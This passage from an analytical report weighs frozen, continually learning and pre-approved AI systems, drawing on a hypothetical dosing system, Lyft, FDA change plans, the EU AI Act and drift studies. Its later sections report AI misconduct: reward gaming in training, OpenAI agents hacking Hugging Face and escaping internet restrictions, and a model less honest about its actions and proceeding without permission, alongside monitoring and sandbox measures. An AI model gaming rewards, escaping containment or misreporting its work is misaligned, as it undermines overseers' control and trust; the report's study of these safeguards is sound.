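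Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming of the reward is easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when the work is bad. They treat each case as a bug report. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes unexpected gaming on artificial tasks too. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and Cursor can change the reward before much harm is done. In a hospital, staff might discover the problem only after a patient has been injured.

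### Lyft's matching system

The ride-hailing company Lyft used continual learning for a more consequential decision, which driver to send to each passenger. The nearest driver is not always the best choice, because each trip also determines where the driver will be available next. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After each match, it updates the estimate:

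V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ slightly discounts later earnings, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the system estimates that a driver in one district will earn $100, and the driver takes a $20 trip to a district where the estimate is $90. Ignoring the discount, the total is $110, which is $10 more than estimated. With α at 0.1, the system raises its estimate for the first district to $101 and uses the new figure when it next matches drivers there.

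Lyft tested the system over about a month in 2021 by switching whole regions between the new system and the old one. It couldn't divide passengers into two groups because both would have drawn on the same drivers. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

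Lyft's experiment is strong evidence that the new system worked better than the old one, but weaker evidence for continual learning. The old system was what Azagirre and colleagues call "myopic", meaning that it did not plan for where a trip would leave the driver. The new one both planned ahead and learned continuously. It could also have planned ahead with a frozen table of values from the previous week, as earlier ride-hailing systems did. The experiment did not compare the learning system with a frozen copy of itself, so nobody can tell how much of the $30 million came from learning, though some of it probably did. In Miami, the system's estimates rose on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to normal several days later, whereas the values in a frozen table would not have changed.

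Lyft's team avoided using a deep neural network for the system because they considered one too hard to inspect for such a critical job. Even so, an early version made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some details of the market. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* gives a similar reason for caution, which is that matching decisions affect people and the algorithm's stability comes first.

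Continuous learning also made other work at Lyft harder. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, one of the system's developers, gives the example of a pricing team that wants to run an experiment. The team needs everything except prices to stay the same, but the matching system keeps changing. A hospital comparing two ways of monitoring kidney function would have the same problem if its dosing system were learning during the comparison.

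### The reply to the safety objection

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. They argue that the world will change whether or not the policy does, so a fixed policy will either become unsafe or need human intervention, and both carry risks. They point to a large body of research on learning safely, including work on agents trained to act cautiously when they meet something unfamiliar. They add that a learning system might adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

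Leading reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver suggest that agents in constant contact with the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They also expect slow real-world steps such as medical studies to limit reckless progress. Such studies are a safeguard only if the system waits for them, which is close to the case for freezing it.

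The first half of the reply is right. The Toronto kidney model failed completely on new images although nobody had changed its weights, so freezing a policy does not make it safe. The second half is less convincing because it treats human intervention only as a risk. People make mistakes when they retrain a system and may react too late, but the learning systems in these cases needed people too. Cursor's staff had to repair Composer's reward, and Lyft spent more than a year testing and refining its algorithm before the full launch. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise operators to monitor safety limits and keep a fallback policy ready. The practical disagreement is therefore whether people should approve a change before it reaches patients or correct it afterwards.

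### Retraining under human approval

Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate form of continual learning. A hospital that installs a new version every three months for as long as it uses the system also never settles on a final policy. The definition of a continual problem therefore gives no reason to prefer a system that updates itself.

Their case against retraining is that performance drops between updates, and that people have to know when and how to update. In an illustrative graph, they draw retraining as a sawtooth below the smoother line of a continual learner. The size of the teeth can be estimated. Suppose the share of wrong doses rises by an amount d for each month that has passed since the training data ended. If a new version takes L months to test and then stays in use for T months, the average increase while it is in use is

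d × (L + T/2)

If d is 0.1 percentage points, testing takes one month and each version stays in use for three, the average increase is 0.25 percentage points. At 20,000 recommendations a day, that is 50 more wrong doses a day. If a five-month silent trial replaced the one-month test, it would be 130. A system that learned every day might avoid most of these errors, but it would add its own whenever it learned something false. The comparison depends heavily on d, and therefore on how fast real systems drift. The formula does not cover sudden changes, such as a new analyser, when the hospital might have to switch the system off until a new version was ready.

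The paper advises operators to ask whether their system receives continuing feedback, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A fixed policy performs worse than one that keeps learning only if all three answers are yes. The paper gives the exploration of other planets and stock trading as examples where human-directed updates may fall short. Drug dosing is a weaker example because pharmacists already know a great deal about it.

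### Late and misleading rewards

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also requires a reward that people can trust. They note that feedback may be rare once a system is deployed, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what the system learns. If a reward arrives too late to connect with a particular action, they think an agent may still learn by comparing how promising different situations seem, but with no reward at all, it has nothing to learn from. Researchers have tried using models to predict missing rewards, but Behdin and colleagues call this an open problem in the changing environments they consider. They limit their position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted".

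This excludes many hospital decisions. By the time a blood test reveals kidney damage, the patient may have received other drugs or become sicker for other reasons. In the vancomycin incident, a reward based on the injury would have penalised the dose instead of the faulty data feed.

Even feedback that Behdin and colleagues consider reliable, such as the rate at which users accept suggestions, can mislead. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and began to measure how much of the accepted text users kept.

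In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) prefer rewards that measure consequences to rewards based on an expert's opinion, because an expert who scores a recommendation in advance can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise. By this reasoning, a dosing system that learned from blood levels could discover better doses than one that learned from pharmacists' approval, and that possibility is the most attractive part of the case for learning. But measured consequences can mislead too. Silver and Sutton suggest a health assistant whose reward includes resting heart rate, which some drugs lower without making a person fitter. They propose using feedback from the user to correct the reward over time. This would help with harms the user can feel, but it could miss early kidney damage, which often causes no symptoms.

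### Errors that cannot be undone

A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match at Lyft usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so these systems can learn partly from their failures without doing much harm. Azagirre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that online reinforcement learning was still mostly limited to games, simulations and relatively low-risk uses. They hoped Lyft's success would encourage others to use it for critical decisions, but results from ride-hailing can't show what would happen where a single error causes permanent injury.

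Cursor's method would also be hard to use on patients. It improves by trying different outputs at random and seeing which succeed, so a dosing system that used it would give some patients a dose other than the one it currently rated best. Doctors vary treatments in clinical trials, but patients consent to those trials and an independent committee can stop them.

The usual measure of success can also favour a policy that injures more patients. Abel and colleagues allow many measures of performance, but their examples are averages of future reward, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) classes their measure as risk-neutral, meaning that rare disasters count only through their effect on the average. The dosing reward is +1 for a drug level in the target range and −10 for kidney damage. Suppose that in every 1,000 patients, one policy reaches the target for 999 and damages the kidneys of one, for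 a total of 989. A second policy reaches the target for 970 and leaves 30 slightly outside it, where they are unharmed but score nothing, so its total is 970. A system that maximised the average would choose the first policy, which would injure 20 patients a day at 20,000 decisions a day.

A penalty above 29 would reverse the choice, so the hospital could fix this example by setting a higher one. But it would have to choose a suitable penalty for every kind of injury before the system started learning. Behdin and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that average reward can hide important differences between agents when some failures are irreversible, and recommend that researchers look for other measures. Their fallback policy would stop a learning system from injuring more patients, but it could not reverse the kidney damage already done.

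## The case for learning within limits approved in advance

The third position, learning within limits that an outside reviewer has already approved, tries to keep some of the benefit of learning without letting an untested update reach patients. Its main attraction is speed. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A later change generally requires another submission. Suppose that this review takes five months, after one month of testing, and that each version then stays in use for three. If the share of wrong doses rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, as in the earlier example, the average increase is

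0.1 × (6 + 3/2) = 0.75 percentage points

At 20,000 recommendations a day, that is 150 more wrong doses a day. Without the five-month review, it would be 50. Approving the change in advance removes the wait for the regulator but keeps the month of testing.

### The FDA's change control plan

The FDA's version is the predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the plan in 2019, published final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA applies the plan to all three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach, but the FDA must authorise the plan along with the device.

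A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. "Improve accuracy over time" would be too vague, because nobody could plan a test for it. A reviewer could more easily assess "Retrain the same network on records from new hospitals to reduce false alarms."

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A protocol for the dosing system would cover where new records come from, which parts of the model may change, what score a new version needs, and how the hospital will learn of an update. The manufacturer also has to link every planned change to the methods that will test it.

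The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It has to cover the changes together as well as one by one, since updates that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined.

### Automatic updates and new submissions

A plan may include both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people carry out, and the manufacturer must state which are which. The manufacturer must also state whether every site will receive the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients.

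A plan under the August 2025 guidance does not, however, give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of the rules for AI-based biosensors. A dosing system that adjusted itself every night could in principle fit under a plan if the manufacturer specified the adjustment and required it to pass an automatic test before taking effect. A plan could not cover a system that might change anything in its policy, because the manufacturer would have no specific change to describe.

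The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress in their summary of the guidance that a plan covers a change only if the manufacturer implements it exactly as authorised. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer cannot lower the pass mark and release it anyway.

Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules. A minor correction may need only a note in the manufacturer's files, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs one too.

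In one of the FDA's examples, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. A plan can cover retraining the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise and release that ability under the same plan, because it is a new claim and nobody has reviewed the evidence for it.

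### An update made under a plan

One example is Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, without surgery. The FDA authorised its change plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a later update to its diagnostic model.

The updated device had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). Its developers kept the data for retraining, tuning and final testing separate, so that no patient appeared in more than one set. They also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients before release, since an improved average could hide worse results for one group.

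Fibresolve remained a locked device. Its developers changed the policy once, offline, and froze it again. The plan let them make this change without a new submission, but it did not let the device learn while diagnosing patients.

### A plan for the dosing system

A short plan for the imaginary hospital's system might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real plan would need clinical evidence for each one.

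| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | **Change A:** the vendor retrains the weights each quarter on the hospital's records. **Change B:** once a month, software adjusts the starting dose for a group of patients by at most 5 per cent. The dose may never differ by more than 15 per cent from the one in version 4.2. |
| Modification protocol: data and retraining | Use only records with a blood test less than 24 hours old at the time of the dose. Keep 10,000 patients aside for testing. Do not change the inputs, the network's design or the reward. |
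| Modification protocol: tests | A new version must recommend no more harmful doses than version 4.2, overall, in patients over 75 and in patients with poor kidney function. Change A also needs a two-week silent trial. |
| Modification protocol: release | The pharmacists' committee approves each Change A. Change B takes effect automatically if it passes. The hospital tells staff about both and keeps version 4.2 ready for rollback. |
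| Impact assessment | **Expected benefit:** fewer doses outside the target range. **Main risks:** kidney damage from high doses, untreated infections from low ones, and wrong conclusions from faulty records. |
| Outside the plan | New drugs, patients under 18, new inputs, permission to place orders, or changes to any limit above. |

The 15 per cent overall limit matters more than the 5 per cent monthly one. Under the monthly limit alone, a system could raise a dose by about 80 per cent in a year, because twelve increases of 5 per cent multiply it by 1.05¹², or about 1.8. The overall limit allows three cuts of 5 per cent, which leave the dose 14.3 per cent below the original. A fourth would leave it 18.5 per cent below, so the software blocks it and the committee has to find out why the system keeps lowering the dose.

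The plan also has to set the 15 per cent limit relative to version 4.2. If the vendor measured it from the latest quarterly version instead, every retraining would restore the full allowance, and Change A and Change B together could move the dose further than either could alone. An impact assessment should find interactions like this one.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They found 43 of 794 (5.4 per cent), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

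Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally get plans authorised, so inexperience with the FDA is probably not the main barrier. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the final guidance appeared only in the second of the three years. Some manufacturers may also have no change in mind specific enough to describe.

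The researchers' four measures of what each plan disclosed did not include whether it allowed continuous learning, so the count can't show that any of the 43 devices learns continuously. Jessica Paulsen said in November 2024 that the FDA had authorised no adaptive device, but the study period continued for more than a year after her statement.

Hospitals may also struggle to find out what a plan permits. The FDA recommends a public summary covering the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how the manufacturer will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on guiding principles for such plans. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the plans but an impact assessment for only 72 per cent. They found all four of the elements they looked for in 72 per cent as well. The missing parts may be in confidential files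 that the FDA can read but a hospital choosing a dosing system cannot.

### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act includes a similar idea. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

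Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned repair that does neither is not a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) also exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. Because the exemption covers performance, the provider has to describe how well the system will work after the changes as well as how it will change.

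Monthly adjustments to the dosing system within the recorded limits would therefore need no new assessment, but extending the system to newborn babies would need one because it would change the system's intended purpose.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail is needed to define the permitted range of changes. The concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device regulation, which a dosing system would have to satisfy as well. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model to borrow from. Until regulators settle the matter, a vendor might write only "retrains on local data within clinically acceptable limits," which would give a reviewer almost no specific limits to approve.

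Article 15 addresses a risk specific to continued learning, that a system's biased outputs can become inputs for its later operation. For example, if doctors followed a system that recommended doses too low for older patients, the next version might learn from the records that those doses were normal. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and take measures against any that remain. The hospital could mark each record that the system influenced and keep a set of older records for comparison.

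None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The later date is therefore more likely to apply to the dosing system.

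### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to consider reviewing training itself before it starts. The dosing vendor can train a candidate on stored records without affecting any patient, but a frontier model often trains as an agent that runs code and uses tools. If its isolation fails, the model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it.

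OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It links a claim, such as "this agent cannot reach the internet", to the reasons and test results that support it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

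According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for evidence in three areas, the first of which is alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. Developers should clean their training data, penalise attempts to cheat the tests and avoid rewarding successful cheating. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for stopping the run. The automated graders that score a model's work should not have access to its written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less informative for monitoring.

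The second heading is containment. After checking that the exercise is safe, developers should let partly trained versions of the model attack the isolated environment, known as a sandbox, and then repair any gaps this reveals. The third is monitoring, which includes detecting harmful actions live and storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. If an urgent alert gets no response within a set time, the affected run should stop automatically.

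These guidelines set a different kind of limit from the one in an FDA plan. The dosing vendor can promise that no starting dose will move by more than 15 per cent, but nobody can promise as precisely how months of reinforcement learning will change a large language model. A training safety case therefore relies more on limiting what the model can access and on stopping it quickly. The hospital could also add such a limit, for example a maximum dose built into the pump that no update can raise.

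The Indian Express also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case for training can't establish that a model is fit for use in a hospital.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI wrote the guidelines after its existing controls failed over the summer. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume.

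*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a wider slowdown at OpenAI. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff trained smaller models, checked the safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

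The conditions for resuming were mostly practical. Work that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, so that a single break-in would no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also extended monitoring from some training runs that used tools to all such runs for models above a certain capability. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watches.

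Anthropic also halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's new conditions did not prevent another failure in September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India dated this to 20 September in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), although another report gives 2 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

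OpenAI resumed training its models on 1 October without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

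By November the company had turned part of this into a standing procedure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released outside the company. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

The pauses show that a developer can stop an expensive training run and make it meet new conditions before restarting. They are weaker evidence that conditions set in advance prevent failures, because the September escape followed a month of work on exactly that problem. The escape probably did less harm than the July attack, but the two incidents differed in too many ways to credit the new safeguards for that.

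### Changes and failures that nobody foresaw

A plan can only describe a change that someone has thought of. A natural plan for the Toronto kidney model, for example, would have allowed retraining on images from new clinic visits but would not have mentioned the file format. The team could have retrained the model around a fault they had not found, while the actual repair would still have fallen under the ordinary rules.

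If a vendor wrote a broader plan to avoid this, each extra permission would add changes that the reviewer has to assess without seeing them, and a plan broad enough for every surprise would amount to permission for unrestricted learning. A useful plan therefore has to leave out some good changes. When the hospital needs one of them, it has to wait, but the delay may do little harm if the hospital can return to an earlier version or to manual dosing in the meantime.

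Unforeseen failures are a harder problem than unforeseen changes, because an update can follow the plan exactly and still cause them. The dosing plan above excludes records with an old blood test only because the vancomycin incident had already exposed the late data feed. Before that incident, a vendor could have written a careful plan without the exclusion, trained the system on the misleading records and passed every test, since the test cases would have come from the same feed.

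*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI encountered a gap of this kind when its staff tried a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The company sees this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. The episode supports that view for an office tool that a few employees can switch off. In a hospital, the first failure used to build a new test might be one that injures a patient, so the earlier stages would have to be silent trials.

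Some safeguards work without anyone predicting the cause of a failure. The plan could require stopping all updates and restoring version 4.2 if the monthly number of kidney injuries rises above a set level, whatever the reason. The FDA and the EU mainly ask what may change, but a dosing plan also needs a rule for when updates must stop. That rule works only if the hospital counts injuries promptly and correctly.

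### Who approves the limits

Approval in advance protects patients only if whoever gives it can refuse. In the US, the FDA can reject the dosing vendor's plan and earns nothing from selling the system. But after authorisation, the vendor runs the tests that the FDA reviewed and decides whether each update has passed. In the EU, independent bodies assess many medical devices, while providers of most other high-risk systems may do their own assessments.

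OpenAI's guidelines place more of the judgement inside the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, with each able to veto the run. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

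Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote when one reviewer sees a danger that the others miss. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If they read the same report, trust the same test and want the same model released, that chance could be close to 50 per cent. Three executives of one company are likely to be closer to the second case.

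OpenAI cancelled a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, which is some evidence that internal review is not only for show. The company's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, so the case shows little about what the reviewers would do if a dangerous model were also very profitable.

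Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed safety cases would be enough, though he thinks full implementation would be a large improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could stop one company from writing easier rules for itself than its rivals follow, but it would still belong to the companies whose training it judged, unless they gave outsiders a vote. The two bodies that OpenAI says may examine its decisions, its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, are both part of the organisation.

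The best argument for outside review in these events is that METR and Redwood found weaknesses when OpenAI had judged its systems ready to restart. But reviewers can find a weakness without having the power to keep a run stopped. A hospital that adopts a change plan can give its pharmacists' committee that power by letting it block any update, even one that has passed every test.

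## How quickly frozen systems go out of date

How quickly a frozen system goes out of date depends on the system. Researchers have found hospital prediction models near both ends of a range from weeks to years. If a frozen dosing system became dangerous within weeks, the hospital would have to let it learn or stop using it, but the hospital could take its time over each update if the system stayed accurate for years.

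### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for a patient's inputs, such as age and kidney function, and y for the outcome, such as a kidney injury. The chance of meeting a particular combination is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how common such patients are and P(y | x) is the chance of that outcome for a patient like that.

Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, P(x). Suppose the hospital opens a ward for frail patients over 80. A given dose still has the same effect on a given patient, but the system makes more mistakes because many more of the patients are now of a kind that was rare in its training data. The Toronto kidney model's problem with file formats was also a change in inputs, and it was present from the first day of the silent trial.

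Many researchers use "concept drift" to mean a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, though some use it for any loss of accuracy over time. Better care can change this relation. If doctors start giving fluids earlier to patients on vancomycin, and the same dose then injures fewer kidneys, a frozen system will still predict the old injury rate and recommend doses that are now too cautious.

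People can also change what they want while both parts of the formula stay the same. Suppose the hospital lowers the top of its target range for vancomycin from 20 to 15 mg/L. A dose that produces a level of 18 now counts as too high, even though the system still predicts blood levels just as well. A learning system would keep aiming for the old range until somebody changed its reward, so it needs a person to update its target as much as a frozen system does.

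Medicine has all three kinds. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in patients, measurements, treatments and patients' preferences, and concludes that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

### Models that decayed

Some of the most detailed measurements come from a study at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026). Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a child arriving in the emergency department would need a hospital bed, then ran it through five years of old records in date order, from July 2019 to June 2024. They forecast each day's demand for beds by adding up the children's probabilities, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would count as 1.2 beds. The hospital admitted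 about 38 children a day.

A version that the team trained once and never updated was wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799. The model still ranked children fairly well by how likely they were to need a bed, but it increasingly underestimated how many would. It lost calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates. A dosing system depends on calibration because the right dose depends on the size of each patient's risk as well as on which patients have higher risk.

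The team also tested versions that they retrained at different intervals:

| Time between retrainings | Average error over five years (beds a day) |
|---|---|
| One week | 2.57 |
| One month | 2.73 |
| Three months | 3.69 |
| Six months | 3.53 |
| One year | 4.08 |
| Three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining could have been due to chance. The patients changed only modestly until January 2022, when COVID-19 began to spread widely in Western Australia. The frozen model did much worse after that.

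The same group found a similar pattern at a hospital for adults and children on the edge of Perth. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on records from 2016 and 2017 and followed its performance from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC over those six years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 it scored on the original data, so a monthly report that tracked only AUROC would have shown no problem. But its forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 60 patients a day.

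Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.02 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Even the retrained versions got worse at forecasting beds over the years. Each one learned from all the earlier records, so the most recent patients had little influence on it.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a faster decline in a model for infections that resist almost every antibiotic. The typical gap between predicted and observed rates was about 6 percentage points on data from before 2024 and about 35 on patients from 2024. However, the model had only 210 training cases, so some of the gap probably came from a weak model and not from changing bacteria.

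### Models that lasted

Other models have needed few corrections. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on operations that US veterans had in 2013, then tracked the models over ten years and nearly 1.6 million more operations. An automatic detector triggered a correction whenever a model's calibration worsened. The model for death within 30 days needed two corrections, in 2014 and 2018, and none during the pandemic. The pneumonia model needed four and the readmission model six. All three needed a correction in the first year, which may mean that the original fit was slightly off.

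A model for intensive care patients in the Polish region of Silesia also decayed slowly. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 admissions between 2010 and 2020. They fitted the model to patients admitted up to November 2016 and tested it on those admitted later. It ranked the later patients by risk of death as accurately as the earlier ones, with an AUROC of 0.795. But it predicted that 44.4 per cent of the later patients would die in intensive care, and 40.5 per cent did.

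Liberski and colleagues use "level drift" for a change in overall risk that leaves the relative importance of each risk factor the same. A hospital can correct it by changing one number. In "structural drift", the weights on the risk factors are no longer right, and the developers have to refit the model.

Some shorter studies also found stable performance. In 2020, *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reported an AUROC of 0.86 for a hospital mortality model in a silent trial, compared with 0.87 in the model's original test. But the death rate had almost halved between the two, and AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted risks fell with it. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reported a modest drop in AUROC for a live model that predicts death after surgery, but the model's original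 data had also included outpatients.

The type of model may also matter. The 2025 review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, stayed well calibrated over time, while models built from decision trees became somewhat overconfident.

These results don't establish a typical rate of decay. Most come from running models on old records, and several cover periods interrupted by a pandemic. A lack of reported decay is also weak evidence that systems stay accurate. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of models for antibiotic resistance, found that only one study had measured drift as it happened, and that study detected some. Evidence from live systems is scarce in other fields too. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini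 and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, and only nine had evaluated it in live production.

### When a good prediction spoils the records

Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change. One of them, a system's effect on its own surroundings, causes a special problem because it can make a working system look as if it has decayed.

Suppose the dosing system also displays each patient's risk of kidney injury at the usual dose, and pharmacists lower the dose whenever that risk is shown as above 20 per cent. Take 1,000 similar patients whose true risk is 40 per cent at the usual dose and 10 per cent at the lower dose.

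1. Version 1, which the vendor trained before anyone used the system, correctly gives these patients a risk of 40 per cent. The pharmacists lower the dose, and 100 patients are injured instead of 400.
2. The records now show 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent and an injury rate of 10 per cent. Version 1 appears to exaggerate the danger fourfold.
3. The vendor retrains the model on these records. Version 2 gives the next 1,000 patients a risk of 10 per cent, so the pharmacists leave the dose alone and 400 patients are injured.
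4. Version 3 learns from those injuries and gives a risk of 40 per cent again.

If the hospital had kept version 1, 100 of every 1,000 patients would have been injured. With retraining, the average is 250. The retraining is naive because it uses the patient's condition at prediction time and the final outcome but ignores what the pharmacists did in between.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the mathematics of this cycle. Let h(ρ) be the injury rate that results when staff see a score of ρ. Each naive retraining then sets the next score to

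ρ(next) = h(ρ)

Higher scores lead to more preventive action, so h falls as ρ rises. Liley and colleagues show that the scores can settle at only one value. If the slope of h at that value is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle and eventually alternate between two values.

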